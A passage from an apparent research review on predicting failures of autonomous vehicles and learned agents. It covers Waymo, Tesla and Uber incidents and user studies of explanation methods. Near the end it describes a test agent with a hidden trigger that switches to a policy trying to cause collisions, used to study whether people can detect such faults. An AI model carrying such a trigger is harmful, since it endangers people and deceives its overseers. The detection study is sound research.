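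The fix didn't fully solve the problem. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by late November and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. A district official told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

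Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to its statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests the problem was partly in recognising the bus's signals, but Waymo has not published what it learned.

In one of the January incidents, the car flagged the right uncertainty, but a remote worker's mistake sent it forward. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car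 drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry to examine whether Waymo's 2025 fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

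### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

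A queue of requests for remote help grows quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes. Meanwhile, the stopped cars hold up traffic. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

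ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A summary of a city hearing from the county transportation authority (SFCTA) lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

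Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It had not prepared for a citywide outage with a much larger fleet. This was therefore mainly an operational failure, although more confident software would have sent fewer requests. Someone who knew the size of the fleet, the rate of requests and the number of staff could have calculated that a jam would occur, but nobody could have foreseen it by watching one car handle one dark junction.

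### When a driver is supposed to take over

Tesla's driver-assistance software relies on the driver to watch the road and step in. In August 2021 NHTSA began to investigate one version, Autopilot, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Most happened after dark, among flashing lights, flares and cones. By June 2022 the agency had identified 16 crashes into stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the hazard for an average of about eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

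NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. The agency concluded that drivers expected more of the system than it could deliver, and that this gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The owners may have driven thousands of miles without incident, but they would have learned little from them about how the system would handle a fire engine parked across a lane at night.

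These crashes only partly meet the test for inclusion. Lit-up accident scenes are much rarer than moving traffic, but NHTSA's main finding was about the drivers, and the public does not know what data Autopilot was trained on. The same uncertainty applies to a newer investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which also requires supervision. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Poor visibility can hide a hazard from the cameras even if the software was trained on plenty of foggy scenes.

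Another investigation began in October 2025 with 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. Red lights are very familiar to any driving system, so these reports provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations unless investigators find something unusual about the junctions.

The NTSB's 2019 report on an Uber test car is still the most detailed public account of what a system computed before a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian,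 because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The changes of category did more harm than a single wrong label would have, because each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane as likely to continue along that lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until very late. The software recognised that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were common, and it expected the safety driver to deal with real emergencies.

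The safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

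Most of these faults were in handwritten design, although the unstable classification came from perception software that was at least partly learned. People often cross away from crosswalks, so a design review could have found the gap without a crash. The safety driver had no chance to foresee the failure, because the car gave no sign that the classification was changing and its first audible warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

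### A good average and strange failures

Potter reports that, by Waymo's own estimate, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the miles they have driven with no human at the wheel. Waymo also chose the human benchmark. Two independent analyses mentioned in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) agreed that the cars were safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

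An average like this can include failures that would baffle a human driver. Robotaxis avoid many of the crashes that people cause through drink, fatigue and distraction, but they also have a few that any attentive person would have avoided. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 18. Even if six of the 18 were avoidable in this way, the reduction would still be 82%.

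Most of the incidents described here don't affect the figure. Waymo reports no collisions in the closed freeway lanes and none from the school-bus behaviour it recalled, so a tally of injury crashes leaves these incidents out, however dangerous they were. According to NHTSA, Waymo had already passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before it offered freeway rides to the public, so those miles provide no evidence of how the cars handle public freeway service.

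Rare failures are easier to observe in a large fleet. A problem that occurs once in ten million miles would arise about every five weeks in Waymo's fleet, at two million miles a week, but about once in 800 years for a person who drives 12,500 miles a year. The failures can also come in clusters because the cars run much the same software. On 18 May, seven of them entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. Seven human drivers might make the same mistake at a badly marked closure, but people don't all interpret cones in the same way.

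### What is missing from the record

The known incidents are not a representative sample. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta school bus incident from a media report, and Austin's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. A city without such cameras would probably have recorded fewer cases even if the cars had behaved the same way. After the power cut, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, told state regulators that the city's records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency services.

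The record also seldom includes the occasions when the cars did well. The 7,000 dark signals are an exception, and Waymo volunteered that number. For school buses, Waymo lists 12 citations related to the behaviour that led to its recall. Its fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September, when it released the faulty software, and mid-November, when it finished the fix. That works out at one citation for every 1.5 million miles. But nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars met in that time, so the share they passed illegally is unknown.

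Companies decide how much to reveal about causes. Waymo left the field for a defect's cause blank in its NHTSA recall filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, though it gave some explanation elsewhere on the forms. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the company as "tight-lipped" in public when regulators asked about the power cut. Official crash reports have gaps too. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* describes a Waymo that stopped for police directing traffic in Austin in May 2026, then moved into the junction and collided with a car. The published version omits the exact date and place, so it is hard to tell whether this is the collision behind the November recall.

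The biggest gap in the evidence on foresight is that hardly anyone writes down a prediction before an incident. Warning signs are easy to find afterwards, but it is hard to know how many similar signs were followed by no incident. The Austin school district came close to a proper forecast when it asked Waymo to keep its cars away at school times, because Waymo disagreed about the risk and more violations followed. But the district gave no probability or expected number of incidents, and it had already seen 19. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, warned in late 2025 that Waymo's rapid expansion was "risking the ultimate tragedy", which is too vague to score as right or wrong.

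## Experiments in which people predict failures from examples of the agent's behaviour

Experiments can collect predictions that people make before they know the outcome, which road records mostly lack. In the simplest experiments, people look at still pictures or short videos of an agent's behaviour and then judge how it will do in another scene. The examples come without explanations, so people have to infer what the agent responds to.

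### How a prototype wrapper chooses an action

The prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net) of Kenny and colleagues makes an agent choose its actions by comparing the current scene with stored examples. An ordinary neural policy has an encoder, which turns the state s (in CarRacing, the image of the track) into a list of numbers z, and a final layer, which turns that list into an action. The list often has around a hundred entries, and a person can't tell from them why the car is steering left. PW-Net keeps the encoder but replaces the final layer with this comparison, which a person can follow.

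People choose the examples, or prototypes, in advance. The code notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)* give four for CarRacing: a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. The encoder computes z = f(s). For each action i and each of its prototypes j, a small projection network h then converts z into a form suited to that particular comparison, zᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(z). The wrapper scores how close the result is to the prototype pᵢⱼ:

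sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ) = log [ ((zᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² + 1) / ((zᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² + ε) ],

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. Each part of the action is a weighted sum of these scores:

a′ᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ · sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ).

People also set the weights W′ by hand, so that a match with the left-turn prototype steers the car left. Only the projection networks learn, by copying the original agent's actions.

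With ε = 0.0001, the similarity score falls quickly as the distance grows.

| Squared distance from the prototype | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

Suppose the left-turn prototype has a steering weight of −1 and the right-turn prototype a weight of +1. If a scene has a squared distance of 0.1 from the left-turn prototype and 10 from the right-turn prototype, the scores are 2.40 and 0.10, and the steering output is −2.40 + 0.10 = −2.30. Borzillo and colleagues' version passes this number through the tanh function, which keeps steering between −1 and +1. The result is −0.98, almost full left. Someone who has the two pictures and the two scores can see why the car is turning.

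When a scene is far from every prototype, all the scores approach zero and so do the steering, gas and brake outputs, so the car rolls straight on. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) describes an image classifier that also uses prototypes but gives no answer when none of them is present. A driving agent can't abstain in this way, because a moving car keeps going without any control input.

The encoder learned from a game without red blocks, so it may produce nearly the same numbers whether or not there is a block on the track. The scene would then stay close to the prototypes, and the wrapper would match it to the accelerating one. An observer who could see the score for that match next to the picture of the block would have strong reason to expect a crash.

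### Which agent the prototypes explain

The similarity scores faithfully explain the wrapped agent, because it calculates its actions from them. But the wrapped agent is a copy of the original, though a close one in CarRacing. Borzillo and colleagues measured an average reward there of 218.57 for PW-Net and 218.41 for the original, with a mean squared difference of 0.06 between their actions. In Pong, PW-Net chose the same action as the original only about 89% of the time. Vamshi and Yang's wrapped agent scored 14.96 in Pong, compared with 12.07 for the original, so the two must have played differently.

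A wrapped agent that closely matches the original on familiar tracks may still differ from it on unfamiliar ones, as the underdetermination argument shows. If a company displayed the wrapper's prototypes while the original agent drove, the explanation could therefore be misleading in the scenes where people most need a good one. It would be safer to let the wrapped agent drive.

The person also sees a picture, while the wrapper compares numbers. A picture of a left turn contains a bend, some grass, a car at a certain angle and perhaps skid marks. The match could depend on any of these, or on a combination that a person would not notice. An observer can tell from the picture which example the agent matched to the scene, but not which features made them match.

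### What people predicted from prototypes

In a user study by Kenny and colleagues, PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than either standard explanation methods or no explanation. Comparing it with other explanations is a harder test than comparing it with none, because any explanation gives people something to think about. According to Vamshi and Yang, the study showed that people can use hand-chosen prototypes to predict both an agent's successes and its failures.

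Choosing prototypes by hand takes time and expertise, and is hardly possible for an agent whose input is a long list of joint angles, so Vamshi and Yang automated the choice. Their method runs the trained agent, records its encoded states and labels each with the dominant action, which in CarRacing is accelerating, braking, steering left or steering right. A small network then learns to place states with the same label close together and states with different labels far apart, while preserving the local structure of the original encoding. It also learns one representative point for each action. The recorded state nearest to that point becomes the prototype, so people always see a real frame from the game.

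The choice of prototypes greatly affects how well the agent drives. In CarRacing, the wrapped agent's reward was within 1% of the original's with prototypes from this method, but fell from about 220 to slightly below zero with a simpler method that used cluster centres as prototypes.

Vamshi and Yang recruited two groups of 25 people for the user study. One group saw the automatically chosen prototypes, and the other saw only a short text saying that no explanation was available and that the car had learned to complete the track as fast as possible "by learning from millions of simulations". Both groups then judged the same 20 scenes, half from the ordinary game and half from the modified one.

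The two groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes, where the car drove safely. For the modified scenes, where it failed, the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang present these results in words and plots, without a significance test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone also judged the same ten failures, so one or two striking scenes could account for much of the difference.

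People saw the same prototypes throughout and had to judge by eye how closely each new scene resembled them. They did not see the similarity scores for each scene, which are the part of PW-Net that could show whether the agent had registered a red block. Vamshi and Yang also describe evaluating the original agent in these scenes, not the wrapped copy. If so, participants had to predict the original agent's behaviour from the wrapped copy's prototypes.

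The study also did not test whether automatic prototypes help people predict failures as well as hand-picked ones do. It compared the two kinds only by asking participants how well each picture represented its action. The ratings were similar for accelerating, and people slightly preferred the hand-picked pictures for the other actions. However, a picture that illustrates braking well may not help people predict when the car will fail to brake.

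The prototypes did not increase people's overall confidence, but confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants used different explanations to identify an agent's goal. Their average confidence was only very weakly correlated with how often they were right. How well they thought they understood the agent and how easy they found the task were also poor guides to their accuracy. A company that asks drivers whether they understand a car's software will therefore learn little about whether they can predict what it will do.

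### How someone could score well without understanding the agent

In Vamshi and Yang's study, every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every familiar one ended safely. A person who knew nothing about the agent could have judged all 20 scenes correctly by calling a scene unsafe whenever it contained a red block or an odd-looking road.

The control group saw the same scenes as the other group, so the odd look of the modified scenes cannot by itself explain why the two groups rated them differently. Both groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly, which suggests that the prototypes didn't just make people warier of every scene.

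But the prototypes may have helped people notice what was new without telling them anything about how the agent decides. They showed ordinary stretches of track, which people could compare with a scene full of red blocks. The control group had only the text, which may have misled them by saying that the car had learned "in this environment". Someone looking at a red block could easily take this to mean that the car had practised with red blocks. A single sentence saying that the agent had never encountered an obstacle might have worked as well as the prototypes.

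Two more control groups would help separate these possibilities. One would see ordinary frames from the agent's training, with no suggestion that the agent uses them to make decisions. The other would see the real prototypes with the labels swapped, so the picture for braking was labelled as accelerating. If these groups predicted failures just as well, the benefit would have come from seeing what the training looked like.

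The test also needs different scenes. The table shows how a person would score by flagging every unfamiliar scene in a test with ten scenes of each kind.

| Scenes in the test | Failures flagged | Safe scenes flagged | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe, unfamiliar and failed (the actual study) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |
| The same, plus unfamiliar and safe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
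| The same again, plus familiar and failed | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 |

Unfamiliar but safe scenes could include a red block on the grass well away from the track, grass in a new colour that the agent ignores, or a new type of road that it happens to follow without trouble. Failures in familiar scenes could come from ordinary bends that the car enters too fast. The researchers would have to run the agent in every scene before sorting the scenes into safe ones and failures, because the agent might depend on something like the colour of the grass.

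Even with these scenes, people could make some correct predictions from common sense alone. Most would expect a block on the track to be more dangerous than one on the grass, whatever they knew about the agent. A stricter test would show the same block on the same track and ask about two agents, one that had lost points for hitting obstacles during training and one that had never encountered any. The first should usually swerve and the second should not. Since the picture is identical, a person can only get both answers right by knowing something about each agent.

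### Clips of important moments

Video can show things a still picture can't, such as how late the car brakes or whether it recovers from a slide. But most driving is uneventful, so an observer who watches random clips may see little except straight road. Policy summaries are meant to show observers the important moments instead.

One way to choose examples for a summary of an agent's behaviour is to look for "critical states", as Huang and colleagues called them in 2018. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a state can count as critical if the agent's estimates of future reward differ greatly between actions. Suppose an agent on a straight road expects a total reward of 212 if it carries on and 208 if it steers left. The gap is only 4, so the choice hardly matters. If the agent reaches a sharp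 bend and expects 205 from steering into it and 120 from going straight on, the gap is 85, so the bend belongs in the summary.

A state can also count as critical if the agent strongly favours one action. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. With two actions, H is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50% and about 0.10 if one has a probability of 98%. A summary of this kind shows the states with the lowest entropy.

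HIGHLIGHTS, a method Amir and Amir published in 2018, is similar but shows short videos instead of single states, and filters them so they aren't all alike. Someone choosing between two agents for an ordinary track could learn a lot from such a summary in a few minutes.

Choosing clips from recordings of an agent is less useful for predicting failures in unfamiliar situations, partly because the clips can only show what the agent has already done. Frost and colleagues give the example of an agent that always starts in the same room. Once it has learned its task well, it may take almost the same path every time. None of its recordings will then show it in the next room, so no selection of clips can show how it behaves there.

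The choice of clips also depends on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong in the situations an observer most needs to see. If an agent's estimates of reward don't change when a red block appears, a summary is no more likely to include the approach to the block than any other stretch of straight road. The CoinRun agent's critic similarly did not respond to the coin. Choosing clips by low entropy has the same weakness, since an agent can strongly favour an action that is about to cause a crash.

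### Showing the agent where it would not normally go

Frost and colleagues tried to solve the first of these problems by moving the agent before recording it. Their method runs the agent in its training environment and pauses it at a random moment. A separate exploration program then takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere it would not normally go. The agent takes control again from there, and people watch what it does. They call these starting points counterfactual states, because each run shows what the agent would have done if it had ended up there.

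The exploration program uses only valid moves, so every starting point is one that the agent could really reach. In many environments, placing the agent at random could put it in a position that is impossible to reach, and clips that begin there would not be useful. The clips will be typical of the agent's behaviour in use if it faces the same starting points and the world responds to its actions as it did in training. When nobody knows where the agent will start, the program spreads the starting points evenly. Someone who expects trouble near the edge of the road could have the program concentrate the starting points there.

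The experiment used a small grid world of four rooms connected by doors, where the agent had to reach a goal. Participants recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk watched ten clips, then answered ten questions. One group saw random clips from the agent's usual starting room. A second group saw clips from the same room that contained the ten states with the lowest entropy. A third group saw clips in which the agent started from locations all over the grid.

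In one task, people saw the agent in a new starting position, from which it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. The other two videos showed a program that always succeeded and a program that failed in a visibly different way. In the other task, people only predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Clips that people watched | Chose the right video | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
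|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| Diverse starting points | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |

Accuracy was only 4% among people who saw the random clips. Guessing would have produced about 33%, so the clips misled them badly. These participants had watched a capable agent reach its goal from its usual room, and most probably picked the video in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

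Diverse clips led to significantly more correct choices than either of the other kinds, but 36.4% is barely better than guessing among the three videos. A person who realised that the agent would fail, but not how, could have ruled out the successful video and scored 50% by guessing between the other two. The task was also unusually easy for these participants, because their clips had already shown the agent failing in the part of the grid that the questions were about.

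In the other task, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With about 20 people per group and ten answers per person, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than ten percentage points, so it might have missed a modest benefit.

The scores of 63% to 69% may also be lower than a person would have got by answering "fail" every time. Frost and colleagues used two agents for this task, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right. If the questions were spread evenly over the four rooms, three quarters of the runs ended in failure, so always answering "fail" would have scored about 75%.

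Using two agents was still a good choice. The same starting position could lead to success with one and failure with the other, so people could not get every answer right by judging the position alone. Vamshi and Yang's study had only one agent, so a person could have had a perfect score by judging only the scene.

The people in the grid-world experiment were crowdworkers, who probably had little experience of learned agents and little time to study the clips closely. Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers, who would have time to get to know an agent and learn how such agents typically fail. A safety driver is probably in between, with hours of experience of one car but perhaps little knowledge of how it learned.

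### When diverse clips should help

Frost and colleagues distinguish five kinds of shift between training and use. They argue that their method should help with three of them, but they tested it only on Shift A. The driving examples in the table are invented.

| Shift | What changes | Driving example | Should diverse clips help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training but usually did not | A car starts half off a familiar track | Yes |
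| B | The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached in training | A car starts on a road with no connection to the training roads | Probably not |
| C | The surroundings change, but the agent's internal representation of them hardly does | A roadside fence disappears, and the encoder's output stays almost the same | Yes |
| D | The world responds differently to the agent's actions everywhere | Every road is icy | Probably not |
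| E | The world responds differently in a few places | There is one patch of oil on the road | Yes, for what the car does after the skid |

In Shift E, people can't learn from the clips that the car will skid on the oil, but they can see what it does once it is facing the wrong way, if the exploration program has turned it that way before.

The red blocks in CarRacing could belong to either B or C, depending on the encoder. If the encoder's output hardly changes when a block appears, the agent will drive as if the track were clear. An observer could then predict the crash from ordinary clips, which show the car accelerating down a clear straight. If the output does change, the agent is in a state it could never have reached in training, and it might brake, swerve or spin. An observer cannot tell from clips of the original game whether the output will change.

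An engineer could test this by putting red blocks into the simulator and running the agent, which is how Vamshi and Yang found its failures. Clips of those runs could still warn the people who have to ride in the car, though the engineer would no longer need them to discover the problem. The exploration program would be harder to build for driving than for the grid world, where Frost and colleagues could write one by hand that reached every part of four small rooms.

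## Experiments with explanations that give reasons: highlighted inputs, altered scenes, rules and language

Prototypes and clips show people what an agent does and leave them to work out why. Highlighted inputs, altered scenes, rules and language explanations also give a reason for its behavior.

Experiments with these explanations have set people three different tasks. The first is diagnosis, such as working out afterwards why a car hit a hay bale. The second is prediction in a familiar scene, such as saying whether the car will change lanes on an ordinary road. The third is prediction in an unfamiliar scene, such as saying whether the car will stop for a hay bale when it has never encountered one. People can be good at diagnosis and still bad at foreseeing failures, because someone diagnosing a failure already knows that something went wrong.

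### Altered scenes

In the arcade game Space Invaders, an altered scene might show that an agent moving left and shooting would move right if one enemy disappeared. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to draw such scenes. One part reduces a game image to a description that omits information about which action the agent chose. Another part rebuilds the image from that description and a set of action probabilities. To alter a scene, the program shifts the agent's internal representation until a different action becomes likely, then redraws the image with the new probabilities.

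Olson and colleagues built a flawed agent that could not see its own ship. Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes, then watched one video of this agent and one of a normal agent. Both agents cleared all the enemies. The participants said which agent they thought was flawed and which of four kinds of object it could not see. Next, they studied 20 frames, ten from each agent, beside altered versions with the differences highlighted, and noted which objects each agent seemed to respond to. They then saw a tally of their own notes and answered the original questions again.

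Thirty participants saw scenes generated by the network. Of these, 17 identified the flawed agent from the videos, and 27 did so after the explanations. About 18 could also name the object the agent could not see, which none could do before. For the other 30, the program retrieved real frames that resembled the original but led to a different action. The number who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance.

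The retrieved frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, even though the program could choose from 25 million. In one pair from the flawed agent, the ship had moved, which hid the fault. In the drawn scenes for this agent, the ship always stayed in place. The agent cannot see the ship, so only changes elsewhere in the scene can alter its action.

Olson and colleagues had no group that answered twice without any explanation, so a second attempt or the tally could account for some of the improvement, although the people shown retrieved frames had both and did not improve. A bigger limitation is that all the participants knew one of the agents was faulty. The drawing network had also learned only from ordinary play, and in another game it once drew two submarines where there should be one. A similar network trained on ordinary CarRacing frames would have no examples of a red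 block to learn from.

A world model, which predicts how an agent's surroundings will change after each action, can also produce altered scenes. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a second model that works backwards, from a later state to an earlier one. When a user names the action they expected, the world model predicts what would have followed, and the backward model generates the situation in which the agent would have chosen that action.

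Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients in a simple game world where nothing changed, then made the agents fail by removing, moving or blocking an object. Seventy people watched four of these failures. For each one, they picked an object and a description of what had happened to it. The chance of guessing both correctly was 1 in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people, chosen at random, also saw the drawn scenes.

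| What had changed | Correct with drawn scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| A necessary object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The drawn scenes clearly helped people diagnose the failures, perhaps because people could compare them with the snapshots and spot the difference. The agents had trained on only one fixed layout, so the drawings probably looked much like it. An ordinary picture from training might have worked just as well, as it might have in Vamshi and Yang's study of prototypes. People who saw the drawings also reported more trust, although they had just watched four failures in a row.

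### Highlighted inputs

A saliency map highlights an agent's inputs in colour. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this across the whole image.

Saliency maps can help people notice that an agent relies on a shortcut. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained a game-playing agent on images with extra pixels that showed the right action. The agent played well but relied on those pixels. Non-experts watched videos of this agent and a normal one, and more of them recognised the normal agent as more robust when the videos included saliency maps.

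The results for prediction are weaker. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues gave 124 people saliency maps of an agent in a strategy game, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group given both had significantly better mental models than the group given neither, but in some situations it predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to video summaries of Pac-Man agents. In most cases the maps did not significantly improve people's performance, and the choice of clips mattered more.

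Highlighting an input does not necessarily show that it caused the agent's decision. Olson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's parameters and some saliency methods still produced the same maps. Such maps can hardly describe what the network learned. They also cite a 2020 study in which Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps of game agents by altering the scenes, and concluded that the maps alone could mislead people.

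Even a map that accurately reflects the network can fail to show what caused its behaviour, as with the invented policies that steer towards grey and away from green. For example, a highlight around a pedestrian on a crossing would fit both a car that brakes for pedestrians and one that brakes for the white stripes.

### Rules, trees and worded reasons

A decision tree presents a policy as a series of questions. In a simple tree for a highway car, the questions might be whether another car is close ahead and, if so, whether the left lane is free. Anyone who can answer the questions for a given scene can work out what the car will do, even if nobody has tested the car there.

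Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of presenting a policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway: a decision tree, a paragraph generated from the tree, a simplified version of the paragraph with a clearer layout, and a short program. All four gave the same information, and the car followed the tree, so all four described its policy accurately.

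The 231 participants watched eight-second clips and chose the car's next few actions from five options. They did this for four clips without an explanation, then again with one. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. A right answer added that rating to their score, and a wrong answer subtracted it. Someone who got two right and two wrong in the first round, all at 0.6, would score 0. If they then got three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, they would score 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0 in the second round.

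After adjusting for initial scores, people with the tree answered about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with either kind of text. The tree and the program also improved the confidence-weighted score more than the simplified text did. Yet people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. A company that chose a format based on customer ratings would probably have picked one of the less helpful ones.

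The video that participants saw before making any predictions also affected their attitude to the agent. Some saw the car reach a finish line, while others saw it crash. The same policy produced both videos.

Tambwekar and Gombolay had no group that repeated the predictions without an explanation, so their results show which format helped more but not how much each helped. Some predictions were about failure, since one possible answer was that the car would crash into the one ahead, but the clips showed ordinary highway traffic rather than an unfamiliar kind of scene.

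Their policy was also unusually easy to explain, because it was a decision tree only three questions deep, taken from a collection of rule sets that people had specified. A network that drives from camera images contains no such tree. Engineers can train a tree to imitate the network, but that tree is only a copy, like the wrapped agent in PW-Net.

Another approach is to explain an action by the rewards and penalties that shaped it. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network for each source of reward alongside the agent. For a source c, the network estimates

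U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from that source alone and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value makes U_c a measure of how strongly the source affects a place, whether it attracts the agent or repels it. When a user asks why the agent did not go another way, the program simulates both routes, compares the average influences along them, and fills in a sentence. It might reply that the lower route passes dangerous blue obstacles and the upper one feels safer.

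In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. One colour of obstacle carried a penalty, but nobody told them which. The software chose that colour after each person's first prediction so that the prediction was always wrong. Everyone then saw the agent's actual route, and most people also received an explanation. They then made two more predictions on new layouts.

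| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence naming the dangerous or attractive objects | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average expected reward for each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of expected reward across the grid | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences worked well partly because they stated the one fact that determined the next two answers. People given the other explanations had to infer from numbers or colours that blue, for example, was dangerous.

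The sentences also come from networks that do not control the agent. The networks' combined estimates matched the agent's actions only 72% to 76% of the time, though agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strongest. The new layouts contained the same kinds of objects, so the experiment tested prediction in familiar scenes. An agent that had never encountered a hay bale would have no reward or penalty for one, so the networks' estimates about it would be unreliable.

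### Letting people choose what to see

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2023) lets people who have a theory about an agent search for particular situations, here in recordings of a simulated highway car. The user picks a starting position, an end position and any conditions in between from drop-down menus, such as starting behind another car in lane 1 and ending in lane 4. The program turns these choices into a logical formula and retrieves matching clips. In a first study with 40 people, most could match queries to descriptions and videos. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly.

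In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to cause collisions. Eight students used the search tool, and five watched a fixed set of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

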